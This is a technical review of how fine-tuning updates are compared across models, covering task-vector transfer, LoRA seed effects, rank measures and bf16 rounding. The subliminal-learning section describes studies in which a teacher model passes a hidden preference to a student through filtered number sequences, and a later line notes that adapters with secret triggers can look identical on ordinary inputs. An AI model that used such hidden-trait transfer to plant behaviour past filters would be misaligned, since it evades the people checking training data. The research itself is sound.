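When a developer replaces a base model with a new one of the same architecture, existing fine-tunes do not carry over. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer them to the new model without any data. They used two CLIP-style models, an old model A and a new model B, trained on different collections of images and captions. They fine-tuned A on a task, took the task vector τ, found a reordering π that aligns A with B, and used B + π(τ).

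Applying *Git Re-Basin* directly to attention can mix units from different heads, which changes the model's function. Rinaldi and colleagues therefore match whole heads first and then the units inside each pair of heads. They compare heads using the singular values of each head's matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns does not change its singular values, so heads can be compared before their units are matched. The same match between A and B can be reused for every task vector from A.

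The table gives the accuracy of B and the change, in percentage points, after adding the task vector at full strength.

| Task | B alone | Unaligned | *Git Re-Basin* matching | Matching heads first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |

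Alignment prevented the damage but transferred little of the skill. Fine-tuning had brought the old model above 95% on every task except textures. To reach that level on satellite images, the new model needed to gain at least 46 points, and the aligned task vector added five. On traffic signs, it needed to gain more than 50 points, and the vector added about one.

Alignment also preserved the model's other abilities. On a separate set of unusual images, the unaligned vectors for satellite images and house numbers each lowered the new model's score by about 16 points, while the aligned vectors lowered it by less than one. Rinaldi and colleagues also used ten labelled examples per class to choose how strongly to apply the task vector in each layer. With this tuning, the aligned vector raised the score on satellite images by 10.0 points and the unaligned vector raised it by 7.9, so most of the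 improvement on that task did not depend on alignment. On house numbers, the aligned vector raised the score by 10.5 points, while the unaligned one lowered it by 16.0.

### What an imperfect match costs

Suppose the search pairs a fraction f of the units in each layer correctly. An entry in a weight matrix between two hidden layers connects one unit in each, so it arrives in the right place only if both pairings are correct. If the pairings are independent, this happens for a fraction q = f² of the entries. Let τ* be the task vector in its ideal position, and assume that its squared length is spread evenly over the entries. The misplaced entries are unrelated to the correct ones and add almost nothing to the inner product, so

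cos(π(τ), τ*) ≈ q  and  ‖π(τ) − τ*‖² ≈ 2(1 − q)‖τ*‖²

If 80% of the units are paired correctly, q = 0.64. With 70%, q = 0.49 and the squared error is 1.02‖τ*‖², slightly more than the error from adding nothing. Scaling the transported vector by q reduces the squared error to (1 − q²)‖τ*‖², which is 0.76‖τ*‖² when q = 0.49. The true loss is probably greater, because some units in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

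The same error lowers measured similarities. If two task vectors from different bases have a true cosine of 0.4 and q is 0.64, the measured cosine will be about 0.26. A low value after alignment can therefore mean either that the two fine-tunes learned different things or that the match was poor.

The opposite mistake is to take any similarity the search finds as evidence of a relationship. In two unrelated layers of random weights, each with 4,096 units and 1,024 incoming weights per unit, the cosine between a random unit from one layer and a random unit from the other is typically about 0.03 in size. But the best of 4,096 candidates reaches about 0.11 on average, and pairing the units one to one lowers this only slightly. After matching, the two full matrices, with four million entries each, therefore have a cosine of about 0.11, more than 200 times the chance level for vectors of that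 size.

A result from a permutation search needs a baseline from the same search on unrelated models. These should have the same architecture, optimizer and number of training steps, but different training data and different random starting weights. Shuffling the entries within each unit's incoming weights gives a baseline that takes less compute, but it destroys general patterns that any trained network might have. For a transported task vector, a useful control is to add the same vector after a random reordering that keeps attention heads intact. If the randomly reordered vector works as well as the one reordered by the search, the match contributed nothing.

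### Transferring changes in outputs

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* avoids the matching problem by describing what fine-tuning did to a model's outputs. It uses models that place images and text in a common space, where a cosine measures how well an image fits a caption. For N images and M captions from a task, it records

D_ij = (fit of image i with caption j after fine-tuning) − (the same fit before)

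The table D has N rows and M columns whatever the model's architecture, so tables from different models can be compared directly. Across six model families and eight tasks, the average cosine similarity was 0.47 between tables for the same task from different models, and 0.23 between tables for different tasks from the same model.

To transfer a task, the method looks for a change to the target model that would produce the table D. In the simpler version, this is a matrix A that acts on the target's image vectors. A least-squares formula gives A, and the change goes into the last layer's weights W:

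W → (I + αA)W

where α sets the strength. The target needs the images and the class names, but no labels and no weights from the source model. A second version trains a low-rank adapter to produce the same table.

In the main test, each target received two tasks from two other models. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 79.1% on the first task and from 61.0% to 72.6% on the second. These gains are 80% and 74% of what the target achieved with tables from its own fine-tuning. Accuracy barely improved on two of the eight tasks, recognizing car models and recognizing scenes. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was not part of the transfer, fell by 3.2 points.

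A random table of the same size lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 32%. Random noise would damage many models, so transferring a single task's table is a better test of specificity. The first task's table alone raised accuracy on that task to 80.6% and left accuracy on the other slightly below its starting point. Reversing the sign of a table lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on its task and by 6.7 points on ImageNet.

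Between models with the same architecture, copying the weight differences without alignment changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The copying did not cause the damage that Rinaldi and colleagues saw, perhaps because the updates were small, low-rank and applied at a quarter of their strength. In the same setting, the table-based edit raised accuracy by 20.9 and 15.7 points.

The method also improved accuracy on related data it had not used. After a transfer based on two collections of aerial photographs, the target gained 5.7 points on a third. The edit therefore changed more than the fit between the images and captions in the tables. However, a table records only the effect on those images and captions, so it cannot show which weights in the source model produced the behaviour.

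### Subliminal learning and the shared base

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it, provides separate evidence that a weight difference depends on its base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it generate data such as number sequences, and filtered out all references to the animal. A "student" model fine-tuned on that data acquired the preference. They saw this transfer when the teacher and student started as copies of the same model, but not when the two were initialized independently.

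A short calculation shows why a shared base should help. Let the teacher have weights θ_base + Δ and let the student start at θ_base. For a small Δ, their outputs on an input differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs under a squared-error loss, its first step with learning rate η is

step ≈ ηJᵀJΔ

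The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from a different base, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons and its slopes are also different, so the step is not guaranteed to be along Δ.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the base model a teacher and student must share for subliminal learning to occur. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered number sequences, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from untuned models. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain of those students over their matched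 controls, in percentage points.

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, 160 million weights | OLMo, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% (35.3) | 86% (9.6) |
| Only the random starting weights | 47% (6.0) | 37% (2.1) |
| Only the data order (Pythia) or the dataset (OLMo) | 16% (1.9) | 48% (3.4) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8) | 37% (2.5) |

Transfer was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, but it exceeded chance in every row. It also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, so this kind of transfer does not require a shared base. Sharing only the random starting weights helped in Pythia but made little difference in OLMo.

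While preparing this comparison, Tang and colleagues discovered that a public set of Pythia models meant to have different starting weights had used the same seed to initialize them. They had to pretrain new models. A researcher who relied on the labels would have attributed the models' similarity to something other than their shared starting weights.

Number frequencies alone carried part of the signal. Tang and colleagues took sequences from an untuned model and replaced each number with one drawn at random from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A frequency table isn't tied to any particular set of weights, although a student's response to it may depend on the student's base model.

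Tang and colleagues also combined teachers and students from different points in the pretraining of one model. A teacher made from the 85,000-step checkpoint produced a stronger preference in later checkpoints than in the 85,000-step checkpoint itself. How well each checkpoint worked as a teacher and as a student explained most of the variation, with a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were. A student that shares the teacher's exact base is therefore not always the most receptive, which the calculation for a single small step does not predict.

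The advantage of a shared base was also inconsistent when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. In one set of 30 pairs of different models, the preference transferred in 26, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher from another model had a stronger effect than one made from the student's own base. The students wrote the training text without references to the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still included those for the animal's name. A higher probability for "bear" means the same thing in any model with that token, so this signal does not depend on shared weights.

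Another experiment limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss. Transfer within one model fell sharply but did not disappear, although some tokens related to the animal may have remained. In a related test, removing the names eliminated almost all transfer from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one.

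## Low-rank adapters: why different seeds give nearly orthogonal updates

Two fine-tuning runs with the same base model and recipe can behave alike and have no loss barrier between them, yet their weight differences from the base can have a cosine near zero. This is normal for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used method for fine-tuning large models with fewer resources. The main cause is a random matrix that each run draws before training starts.

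### How an adapter works

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

ΔW = sBA

If W turns n input numbers into m output numbers, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The scale s is fixed. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. The rank r is small, often 16 or 32. For a matrix with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts about a million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 adjusts 32,768. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so before the first step the model behaves exactly like the base model.

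As in an attention head, the two factors are not unique, since for any invertible r × r matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

If M is minus the identity, every entry of both factors changes sign. The cosine between the old and new B is −1, but the update BA is unchanged. Comparing these products avoids the problem, but they still depend heavily on the seed.

### Where the r/n rule comes from

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix W, and set s = 1 for simplicity. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. At the first step B is zero, so A does not move and B moves to −ηGAᵀ, where η is the learning rate. The update is then

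ΔW ≈ −ηGAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have moved W by −ηG. The extra factor AᵀA comes from the random starting values. Random rows with many entries are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so AᵀA is close to a multiple of P, the projection onto the r-dimensional space that A's rows span. The adapter can respond only to the part of an input that lies in this space. A doesn't limit the output directions in this way, because every column of ΔW is a combination of G's columns for any A.

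Two seeds give two random projections, P₁ and P₂. A projection onto r out of n dimensions keeps r/n of a vector's squared length on average, and the average of P over all seeds is (r/n)I. Therefore

average of ⟨GP₁, GP₂⟩ = (r/n)²‖G‖²

average of ‖GP₁‖² = (r/n)‖G‖²

Dividing the first by the second gives an expected cosine of about r/n. For r = 16 and n = 1,024, this is 0.016, an angle of 89°. The cosine for a single matrix varies around this value. If G has one dominant input direction, it varies by about 1/√n, or 0.03, so it can easily be negative.

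The average of GP over seeds is (r/n)G, so the part these early updates share is a scaled-down step of full fine-tuning. Reaching a cosine of 0.71 with that step requires averaging 64 such adapters, according to the averaging formula for the shared part.

The expected cosine between seeds is r/n only while A stays near its starting values. Once B is no longer zero, the gradient BᵀG moves A's rows towards input directions that matter for the task, and these are the same in every run. Suppose G has a single input direction v. With 1,024 inputs, the component of a random row of A along v is only about 3% of the row's length. If training moves every row by another 3% of its length along v, doubling that component, the expected cosine rises from 0.016 to about 0.06. So r/n is close to a minimum, and cosines between seeds should rise with the learning rate and the length of training.

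### Four tests with new seeds

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* by training rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-4B on a stronger model's solutions to maths problems. When they repeated a run with a second seed, the cosine between the two updates was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at a rate a hundred times higher. Most of the adapted matrices take 2,560 inputs, so r/n is 0.0125 for them. Both cosines are above that and rise with the learning rate, as expected if A moves during training.

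They also split each update ΔW into its singular directions, giving a sum of terms that each detect one input direction and write one output direction. Between seeds, the strongest output directions had a cosine of 0.99 and the strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.07, as the formula −ηGAᵀA predicts. The loss halfway between the two updates was only 0.004 higher, so there was almost no barrier between them.

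Nikolich and colleagues interpolated the products. Averaging the factors A and B separately gives something else:

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Averaging the A and B factors separately and then multiplying them gives half of the intended average plus two cross terms, in which one run's B is applied to the output of the other run's A. These cross terms could create a barrier between the runs even when the updates themselves average well. Similar cross terms may have contributed to the barrier that Qin and colleagues found between small modules inserted into T5.

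Three other studies repeated adapter training with new seeds. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* used 15 seeds to adapt a model with text, sound and video inputs to predict the brain scans of people watching films. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* fine-tuned three image-and-text models on satellite images and on textures, with three seeds each. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) used two seeds to adapt an image generator to microscope slides of normal tissue, so that it would flag folds, ink and air bubbles as abnormal.

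| Study | Rank | Cosine of updates from different seeds | Agreement in what the adapters do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolich and colleagues | 32 | 0.07 to 0.36 | No barrier at the midpoint |
| *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | 16 | 0.026 | Changes in predictions correlate at 0.934 |
| *Platonic Task Arithmetic* | 4 | 0.14 to 0.24 | Changes in image–caption fit have a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97 |
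| Moutselos and Maglogiannis | 16 | About 0.4 | 1.6% and 1.2% of clean tissue wrongly flagged |

The cosine of 0.4 is calculated from relative distances. Moutselos and Maglogiannis report distances of 1.08 to 1.10 between seeds and call the updates nearly orthogonal, but perpendicular updates of equal length would be 1.41 apart. For updates of equal length, the relative distance d and the cosine are linked by d² = 2(1 − cos), so a distance of 1.09 means a cosine of about 0.4. The brain-encoding adapters, at a distance of 1.396, are almost perpendicular.

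For the rank-4 adapters with 1,024 inputs, r/n is 0.004, but the measured cosines are at least 35 times as high. In the simple case with one input direction, A's rows would have to move by about a fifth of their length to produce a cosine of 0.19, which seems plausible for a full training run. So r/n explains why the cosines are low, but it predicts their values poorly.

### How perpendicular updates can have the same effect

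The ordinary cosine gives every input direction equal weight, although a model's activations vary far more along some directions than along others. To compare what two updates do to real inputs x, one can average the inner product of their outputs:

average of ⟨ΔW₁x, ΔW₂x⟩ = tr(ΔW₁ΣΔW₂ᵀ)

Here Σ is the average of xxᵀ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose two updates write the same output direction, and their input directions have length 1. Each input direction has a component of 0.125 along v, and the remainders are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the updates is then 0.125², or 0.016. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the updates' outputs also correlate at 0.016. The correlation rises to 0.61 if the inputs' variance along v is 100 times that in any other direction, and to 0.94 if it is 1,000 times. High-variance input directions also tend to dominate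 the gradient G, because G is a sum of terms that each contain an input x.

This effect accounts for only part of the agreement in the brain-encoding study. On real inputs, the change that a single adapted matrix made to its output had a cosine of 0.151 between seeds, compared with 0.026 for the weight updates. Agreement between seeds on the change in the model's activations rose from 0.355 in the first layer to 0.595 by the sixteenth, and to 0.860 at the layer used for prediction. This rise was slower than it would be if each layer added independent noise that averaged out with depth. A noise model fitted to the first layer predicted agreement of 0.82 to 0.87 by the eighth layer, but the measured values were 0.43 to 0.54. It is still unclear why the agreement keeps rising.

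The adapters were nearly interchangeable in use. Each run also trained a readout, which turns the activations into predicted brain responses. Combining one seed's adapter with another seed's readout lowered the score by at most 0.0024, while the adapter had raised it by 0.036, to 0.326. The part of each seed's predictions that differed from the consensus had essentially no correlation with the brain data (−0.003).

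### Two opposite errors

The first error is to conclude from a near-zero cosine that two adapters trained with different seeds learned different things. The table contains four counterexamples in which both adapters had the same training content.

Giving every run the same seed, as many experimenters do for control, leads to the opposite error. Moutselos and Maglogiannis trained adapters with one seed on differently selected sets of tissue images. The updates were only 0.21 to 0.39 apart, corresponding to cosines of 0.92 to 0.98. Yet one change in the selection method reduced the share of clean tissue wrongly flagged from 10.3% to 1.6%. Changing the seed had moved the weights about three times as far but changed that share by less than half a percentage point.

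Sharing A does not make two updates more similar on average. If two kinds of training have gradients G₁ and G₂, the average cosine between G₁P and G₂P is close to the cosine between G₁ and G₂. But sharing A makes chance resemblance more likely, because all inputs pass through the same r directions. Two unrelated input directions in a 1,024-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. After projection onto the same 16 dimensions, the typical magnitude is 0.25. A shared seed usually also fixes the order of the examples, so any chance effects of that order influence both runs.

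These errors become worse when a study mixes the two designs. Nikolich and colleagues compared plain imitation of all the solutions with imitation of only the correct ones. The cosine between the two losses' updates was 0.996 with a shared seed, while one loss trained with two seeds gave 0.07 to 0.36. We can't tell from these results whether the seed or the loss has the larger effect, because the first comparison holds A fixed and the second does not. They do show that the two losses would not reach a cosine of 0.996 with separate seeds.

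### Six losses and a doubtful barrier

In their main experiment, Nikolich and colleagues compared six losses, all with the same seed. Three of them train the model to imitate solutions and differ only in how they treat wrong ones: SFT includes them, RFT drops them, and RIFT weights them by reward. The cosines between these three updates were about 0.97 to 0.98. The cosine with SFT was 0.57 for DFT, which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it. It was about 0.74 for offline GRPO, which scores each solution against others for the same problem, and about 0.06 for DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse solution.

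The low value for DPO follows a different pattern from the low value between seeds. Between seeds, the output directions agreed but the input directions did not. Between DPO and the imitation losses, the strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.66 to 0.70, while the strongest output directions had a cosine of only 0.11. The shared A probably explains some of the input agreement, but it cannot explain the output disagreement.

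The difference may come from the learning rate and data rather than the loss. DPO used a tenth of the others' learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs, while the others trained on about 75,000 solutions. A tenfold change in learning rate alone lowered the cosine between otherwise identical runs to about 0.55. DPO also scored highest on a set of grade-school maths problems, with 93.5% against 87% to 88% for the others, but the base model scored 94.0% before any of this training. The DPO update was about 13 times smaller than the SFT update, so DPO may have scored highest mainly because it changed the model least.

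Nikolich and colleagues also report a sharp barrier between RIFT and DPO, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 along the path. The loss is 2.25 at the RIFT end and 8.64 at the DPO end, so these values only rise. A steady rise can still include a barrier, which requires a loss above the weighted average of the two ends. For example, losses of 2, 5 and 6 at evenly spaced points rise steadily, but the middle one is 1 above the average of the ends. For RIFT and DPO, the weighted average is 5.45 at the midpoint and reaches 7.06 three quarters of the way to DPO. If the reported loss of 7.06 comes from a point before that, there is a barrier, of at most about 1.6 if the point is in the second half of the path. If it comes from a later point, these numbers show no barrier.

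The choice of loss is a bigger problem. The loss is high when a model assigns low probability to the correct final answer directly after the question. The DPO model writes long solutions before it answers, so it assigns very low probability to an immediate answer and has the highest loss of the models, despite its high accuracy. The rise in loss along the path may therefore reflect a growing tendency to reason first. Having the merged models solve the problems and scoring their answers would test more directly whether mixing destroys the ability.

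### Do multiplication strategies have separate weights?

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, compared adapters to study how language models multiply. They trained one adapter for each of three methods: column multiplication, splitting a number into parts (47 × 36 as 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), and rounding followed by a correction. The cosines between the adapters were 0.07 to 0.12 in a model with 30 billion weights and 0.03 to 0.06 in one with 235 billion. They take these low cosines as a sign that the methods use distinct subspaces of the weights.

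They also retrained adapters for the same method with new seeds, which is the right check. The cosines between these reruns were 0.255 in the smaller model and 0.148 in the larger one, compared with averages of 0.106 and 0.045 between methods. Different methods therefore differ more than reruns of one method. But even when only the seed changes, the cosine is no higher than 0.255, so a cosine of 0.106 is much further from "unrelated" than it appears.

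What the comparison means depends on the seeds of the three main adapters, which Balter and colleagues do not state. If the seeds differed, the shared-plus-specific model gives a correction. Noise between runs shrinks the cosine between methods by the same factor c that limits reruns of one method, so

cosine between the shared parts ≈ (cosine between methods) / c

This gives 0.106/0.255 = 0.41 for the smaller model and 0.045/0.148 = 0.30 for the larger one. The reproducible parts of the updates would then overlap substantially, and most of the near-orthogonality would be seed noise. If the three adapters shared a seed, the low cosines are much stronger evidence that the updates differ, but reruns with new seeds are the wrong comparison.

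Even clearly different updates might not reflect different strategies. Each adapter was trained on problems that suited its method, such as numbers close to 50 or 100 for rounding, so the problems differed as well as the reasoning. The adapters also lowered accuracy. In 432 comparisons per model, they changed whether the answer was correct 114 times in the smaller model, with 1 improvement, and 121 times in the larger one, with 4 improvements. Balter and colleagues trained a fourth adapter on the layout of worked solutions without any particular method, and it also lowered accuracy. Its cosine with the other three would help separate strategy from layout, but they left it out of their weight comparison.

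### Three remedies compared

One remedy is to use the same random A in every run while still varying the order of the data. If A stays frozen and its rows are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between two updates equals the cosine between their B matrices, and different random input spaces no longer hide what the runs share. The result may depend on the chosen A, so the experiment needs repeating with a few others. This remedy can't be applied to adapters that other people have already trained.

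Even when two adapters share the same A, the distance between them does not measure how differently they behave. In the tissue study, each comparison was between adapters trained with the same seed. Removing images with marker ink from the training set moved the adapter by 0.26 and left the share of wrongly flagged tissue at about 10%. Changing the selection method moved it by 0.32 and cut that share by more than a factor of six. Switching to a third selection method moved it by 0.22 and nearly halved the remaining share.

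Comparing output directions works for finished adapters and needs no data. In the test by Nikolich and colleagues, the similarity was 0.99 between seeds and 0.11 between DPO and imitation. But this measure doesn't show which inputs trigger the change. An adapter that makes a model refuse questions about chemistry and one that makes it refuse questions about elections may have nearly the same output direction. They differ on the input side, where the seed adds most of its noise. Averaging over seeds can recover the input side, but it takes many runs. With a cosine of 0.07 between runs, the average needs about 13 runs to reach a cosine of 0.7 with the shared part.

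The brain-encoding study recommends comparing activations instead of weights. A researcher runs both adapted models and the base model on the same inputs, subtracts the base model's activations from those of each adapted model, and compares the two differences. Moutselos and Maglogiannis similarly compared the model's errors on tissue with large clear spaces, such as fat and lung. A better training set lowered the error by 0.039, about seven times the difference between seeds, although comparing the weights had suggested the opposite.

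Activations are the best of the three for deciding whether two adapters do the same thing, but only on the inputs tested. Two adapters with different secret triggers could match on every ordinary text. Comparing one matrix at a time is also not enough, since agreement between the brain-encoding adapters was only 0.151 by that comparison but 0.860 after the layers had acted together. Researchers still need a common A or an average over many seeds to find where in the weights a shared behaviour lies.

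## Size, rank and sparsity of an update compared with noise

A rank-16 adapter can change each weight matrix in at most 16 directions. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so researchers measure how large an update is, how many directions it uses and how many weights it changes. They often take a low rank or a small number of changed weights as a sign that training made a narrow, targeted adjustment. These measurements are hard to interpret without knowing what values noise alone would produce.

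### Three ways to count directions

Splitting a weight difference Δ with m rows and n columns into its singular directions gives the sum

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here r is the smaller of m and n, vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is an output direction, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the i-th term. The squares of the singular values add up to the energy ‖Δ‖².

The rank is the number of singular values above zero. For a fully fine-tuned matrix this is nearly always r, so researchers use softer measures:

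- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it is k.
- The stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁², the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Its threshold count is 100, its effective rank is 88 and its stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. The stable rank is much lower because it depends mostly on the strongest direction, while the other two measures depend mostly on the 99 weak ones.

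For a matrix of independent random entries with variance 1, the energy is about mn and the largest singular value is about √m + √n. The stable rank of noise is therefore about

mn / (√m + √n)²

A random square matrix with n rows has a stable rank of about n² / (2√n)² = n/4. For an 896 × 896 matrix, that is about 224, a quarter of the maximum. For a 4,864 × 896 matrix, the stable rank is 49% of the maximum. Altaf subtracted one random initialization of Qwen2.5-0.5B from another and found that the stable rank for every matrix shape matched the formula to within 0.01 of the maximum rank.

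### Close to noise by one measure and far from it by another

Altaf fine-tuned this model on 10,000 instructions with answers, on encyclopedia articles, on Python code, and on the same articles with the words in each shuffled. All four runs used the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens. His preference run and its half-swapped control, both described earlier, started from the instruction model and used DPO. The table gives each measure as a fraction of the maximum rank, averaged over the matrices.

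| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank | Energy in strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Encyclopedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Shuffled-word update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO update, half of pairs swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
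| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

The instruction update is at 97% of full rank by the threshold count, just below noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measurements are correct. They differ because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that holds most of the energy. The threshold is also arbitrary, and raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value widens the gap to noise from 2% to 18%.

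The weight differences between thirteen pairs of released models, with up to eight billion weights, show the same pattern. The differences have threshold counts that are 91% to 99% of the maximum, but stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than noise.

Pretrained weights also differ from noise, so finding that an update does is not enough to show that instruction training has a distinctive effect. That requires a comparison with other kinds of training. On Qwen, training on instructions, encyclopedia text and code gave stable ranks within 0.005 of each other. Repeating each run with a new seed and a new sample of data changed the value by at most 0.0014. The stable rank is therefore highly reproducible but not specific to instruction training.

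The data did make a reliable difference on a second model, SmolLM2-360M. The stable rank was 0.020 for encyclopedia text, 0.025 for instructions and 0.034 for code, and changing the seed moved these values by at most 0.0003. But the value for instructions still fell between the values for the two kinds of ordinary text. The number of optimizer steps also affected the stable rank. The code runs had taken fewer steps because code files are long. When Altaf matched the number of steps, the stable rank for code on Qwen rose from 0.094 to 0.114, a larger change than any difference between the three datasets.

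Training on shuffled words produced the most concentrated update on both models. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy. A model can learn little from text in random order beyond which words are common, so a concentrated update is poor evidence of a focused new skill. Altaf has no explanation for the result. The link to word frequency in late layers does not explain it, because the instruction and code runs show the same link. He trained on shuffled words only once per model.

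The data affected the directions of the updates much more than their singular values. The updates from two instruction runs had a cosine of 0.189 on Qwen and 0.420 on SmolLM2, while those from an instruction run and a code run had a cosine of 0.003 on Qwen and 0.004 on SmolLM2. In Laya, where the recipes shared most of their examples, the cosine between recipes was 0.41.

### Randomly swapped preferences

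The swapped DPO control learned no preference, but its update was the same size as the real DPO update and had almost the same stable rank (0.055 against 0.053). Learning the preferences can therefore explain almost none of the shape of the real update's spectrum.

Comparing the strongest directions did not distinguish the real DPO runs from the control either. Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions in each matrix and measured the overlap between the spaces they span, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.28 between two real runs and 0.27 between a real run and the control. The measure does not depend on sign, so an update and its exact opposite would score 1. Sign is essential here because swapping a pair reverses its preference.

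The ordinary cosine, which keeps the sign, did separate the runs. It was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. The fairest comparison is between 0.084 and 0.001, because the second real run shares 16% of the first run's pairs and 16% of the control's. However, the shared pairs have the same labels in both real runs, while about half of them are reversed in the control, so they could raise the cosine between the real runs without affecting the cosine with the control. Shared examples are not necessary for a cosine of this size, since two encyclopedia runs with 1% of their text in common reached 0.080. It is still unclear how much of the 0.084 comes from the preference itself.

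### A rank that barely changes, and the Timber edit

Some researchers measure the rank of the full weights before and after training instead of the rank of the update. In *Timber* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed the effective rank of the weight matrices and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of their model pairs and found changes of 0.13% and 0.06%.

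A random update of the same size changed it by only about 0.5%, but that noise ruined Qwen3-0.6B's score on grade-school maths problems (the GSM8K set). Even when Altaf gave the random update exactly the same singular values as the real one and changed only the directions, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. An update that produces a working assistant can therefore have the same size and the same rank, by every measure, as one that ruins the model. Altaf concludes only that this measurement cannot settle whether post-training is deep.

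Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit to improve released assistants. It computes the effective rank k of each matrix's update, keeps the k strongest directions unchanged and shrinks the rest, usually to 20% of their strength. But an update's effective rank is close to that of noise, so k is large. For Qwen3-0.6B, the edit leaves 83% of the update's directions and 98.9% of its energy unchanged.

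Altaf compared this with two larger edits. One used the stable rank as the cutoff and so shrank many more directions. The other shrank the whole update evenly to the size it had after the stable-rank edit. He tested them on GSM8K and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, which Wu and colleagues had also used.

| Edit | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, any of eight attempts | GPQA, average accuracy |
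|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% | 25.9% |
| Timber, weak directions at 20% | 62.3% | 85.3% | 26.9% |
| Stable-rank cutoff | 62.9% | 86.9% | 21.3% |
| Whole update shrunk evenly | 65.8% | 87.8% | 22.9% |

Timber's edit had no detectable effect on either test. Shrinking the whole update evenly worked best on GSM8K, raising single-attempt accuracy by 3.4 points (95% interval 2.4 to 4.5). On GPQA it lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, though the interval just includes zero. The two larger edits were both stronger on GPQA than on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the stable-rank edit cut the weak directions to 50% of their size, and the even version cut the whole update to 75%. On GPQA, the stable-rank edit cut the weak directions to 20%, which puts the matching even version at about two thirds.

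The GPQA result is also hard to interpret because the unedited model barely beats chance, which is 25% with four options. Wu and colleagues reported a gain of 5.1 points on GPQA. Altaf's interval for Timber runs from −2.1 to +4.0, which excludes a gain that large under his settings but not a gain of one to three points. His prompts and answer limits differed from theirs, and he did not test the model's thinking mode.

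### Changes too small to store

Most released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than half that gap, about 0.00006, can disappear in rounding. The gaps are wider for larger weights, so a change generally has to exceed roughly 1/512 to 1/256 of a weight's size to move it to a new stored value.

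The Adam optimizer moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a weight near 0.02 needs about 20 accumulated steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes. If the weight is stored only in bf16, rounding erases each small step and the weight never changes. Many training programs therefore keep a 32-bit master copy, where small steps accumulate, and use bf16 only for computation.

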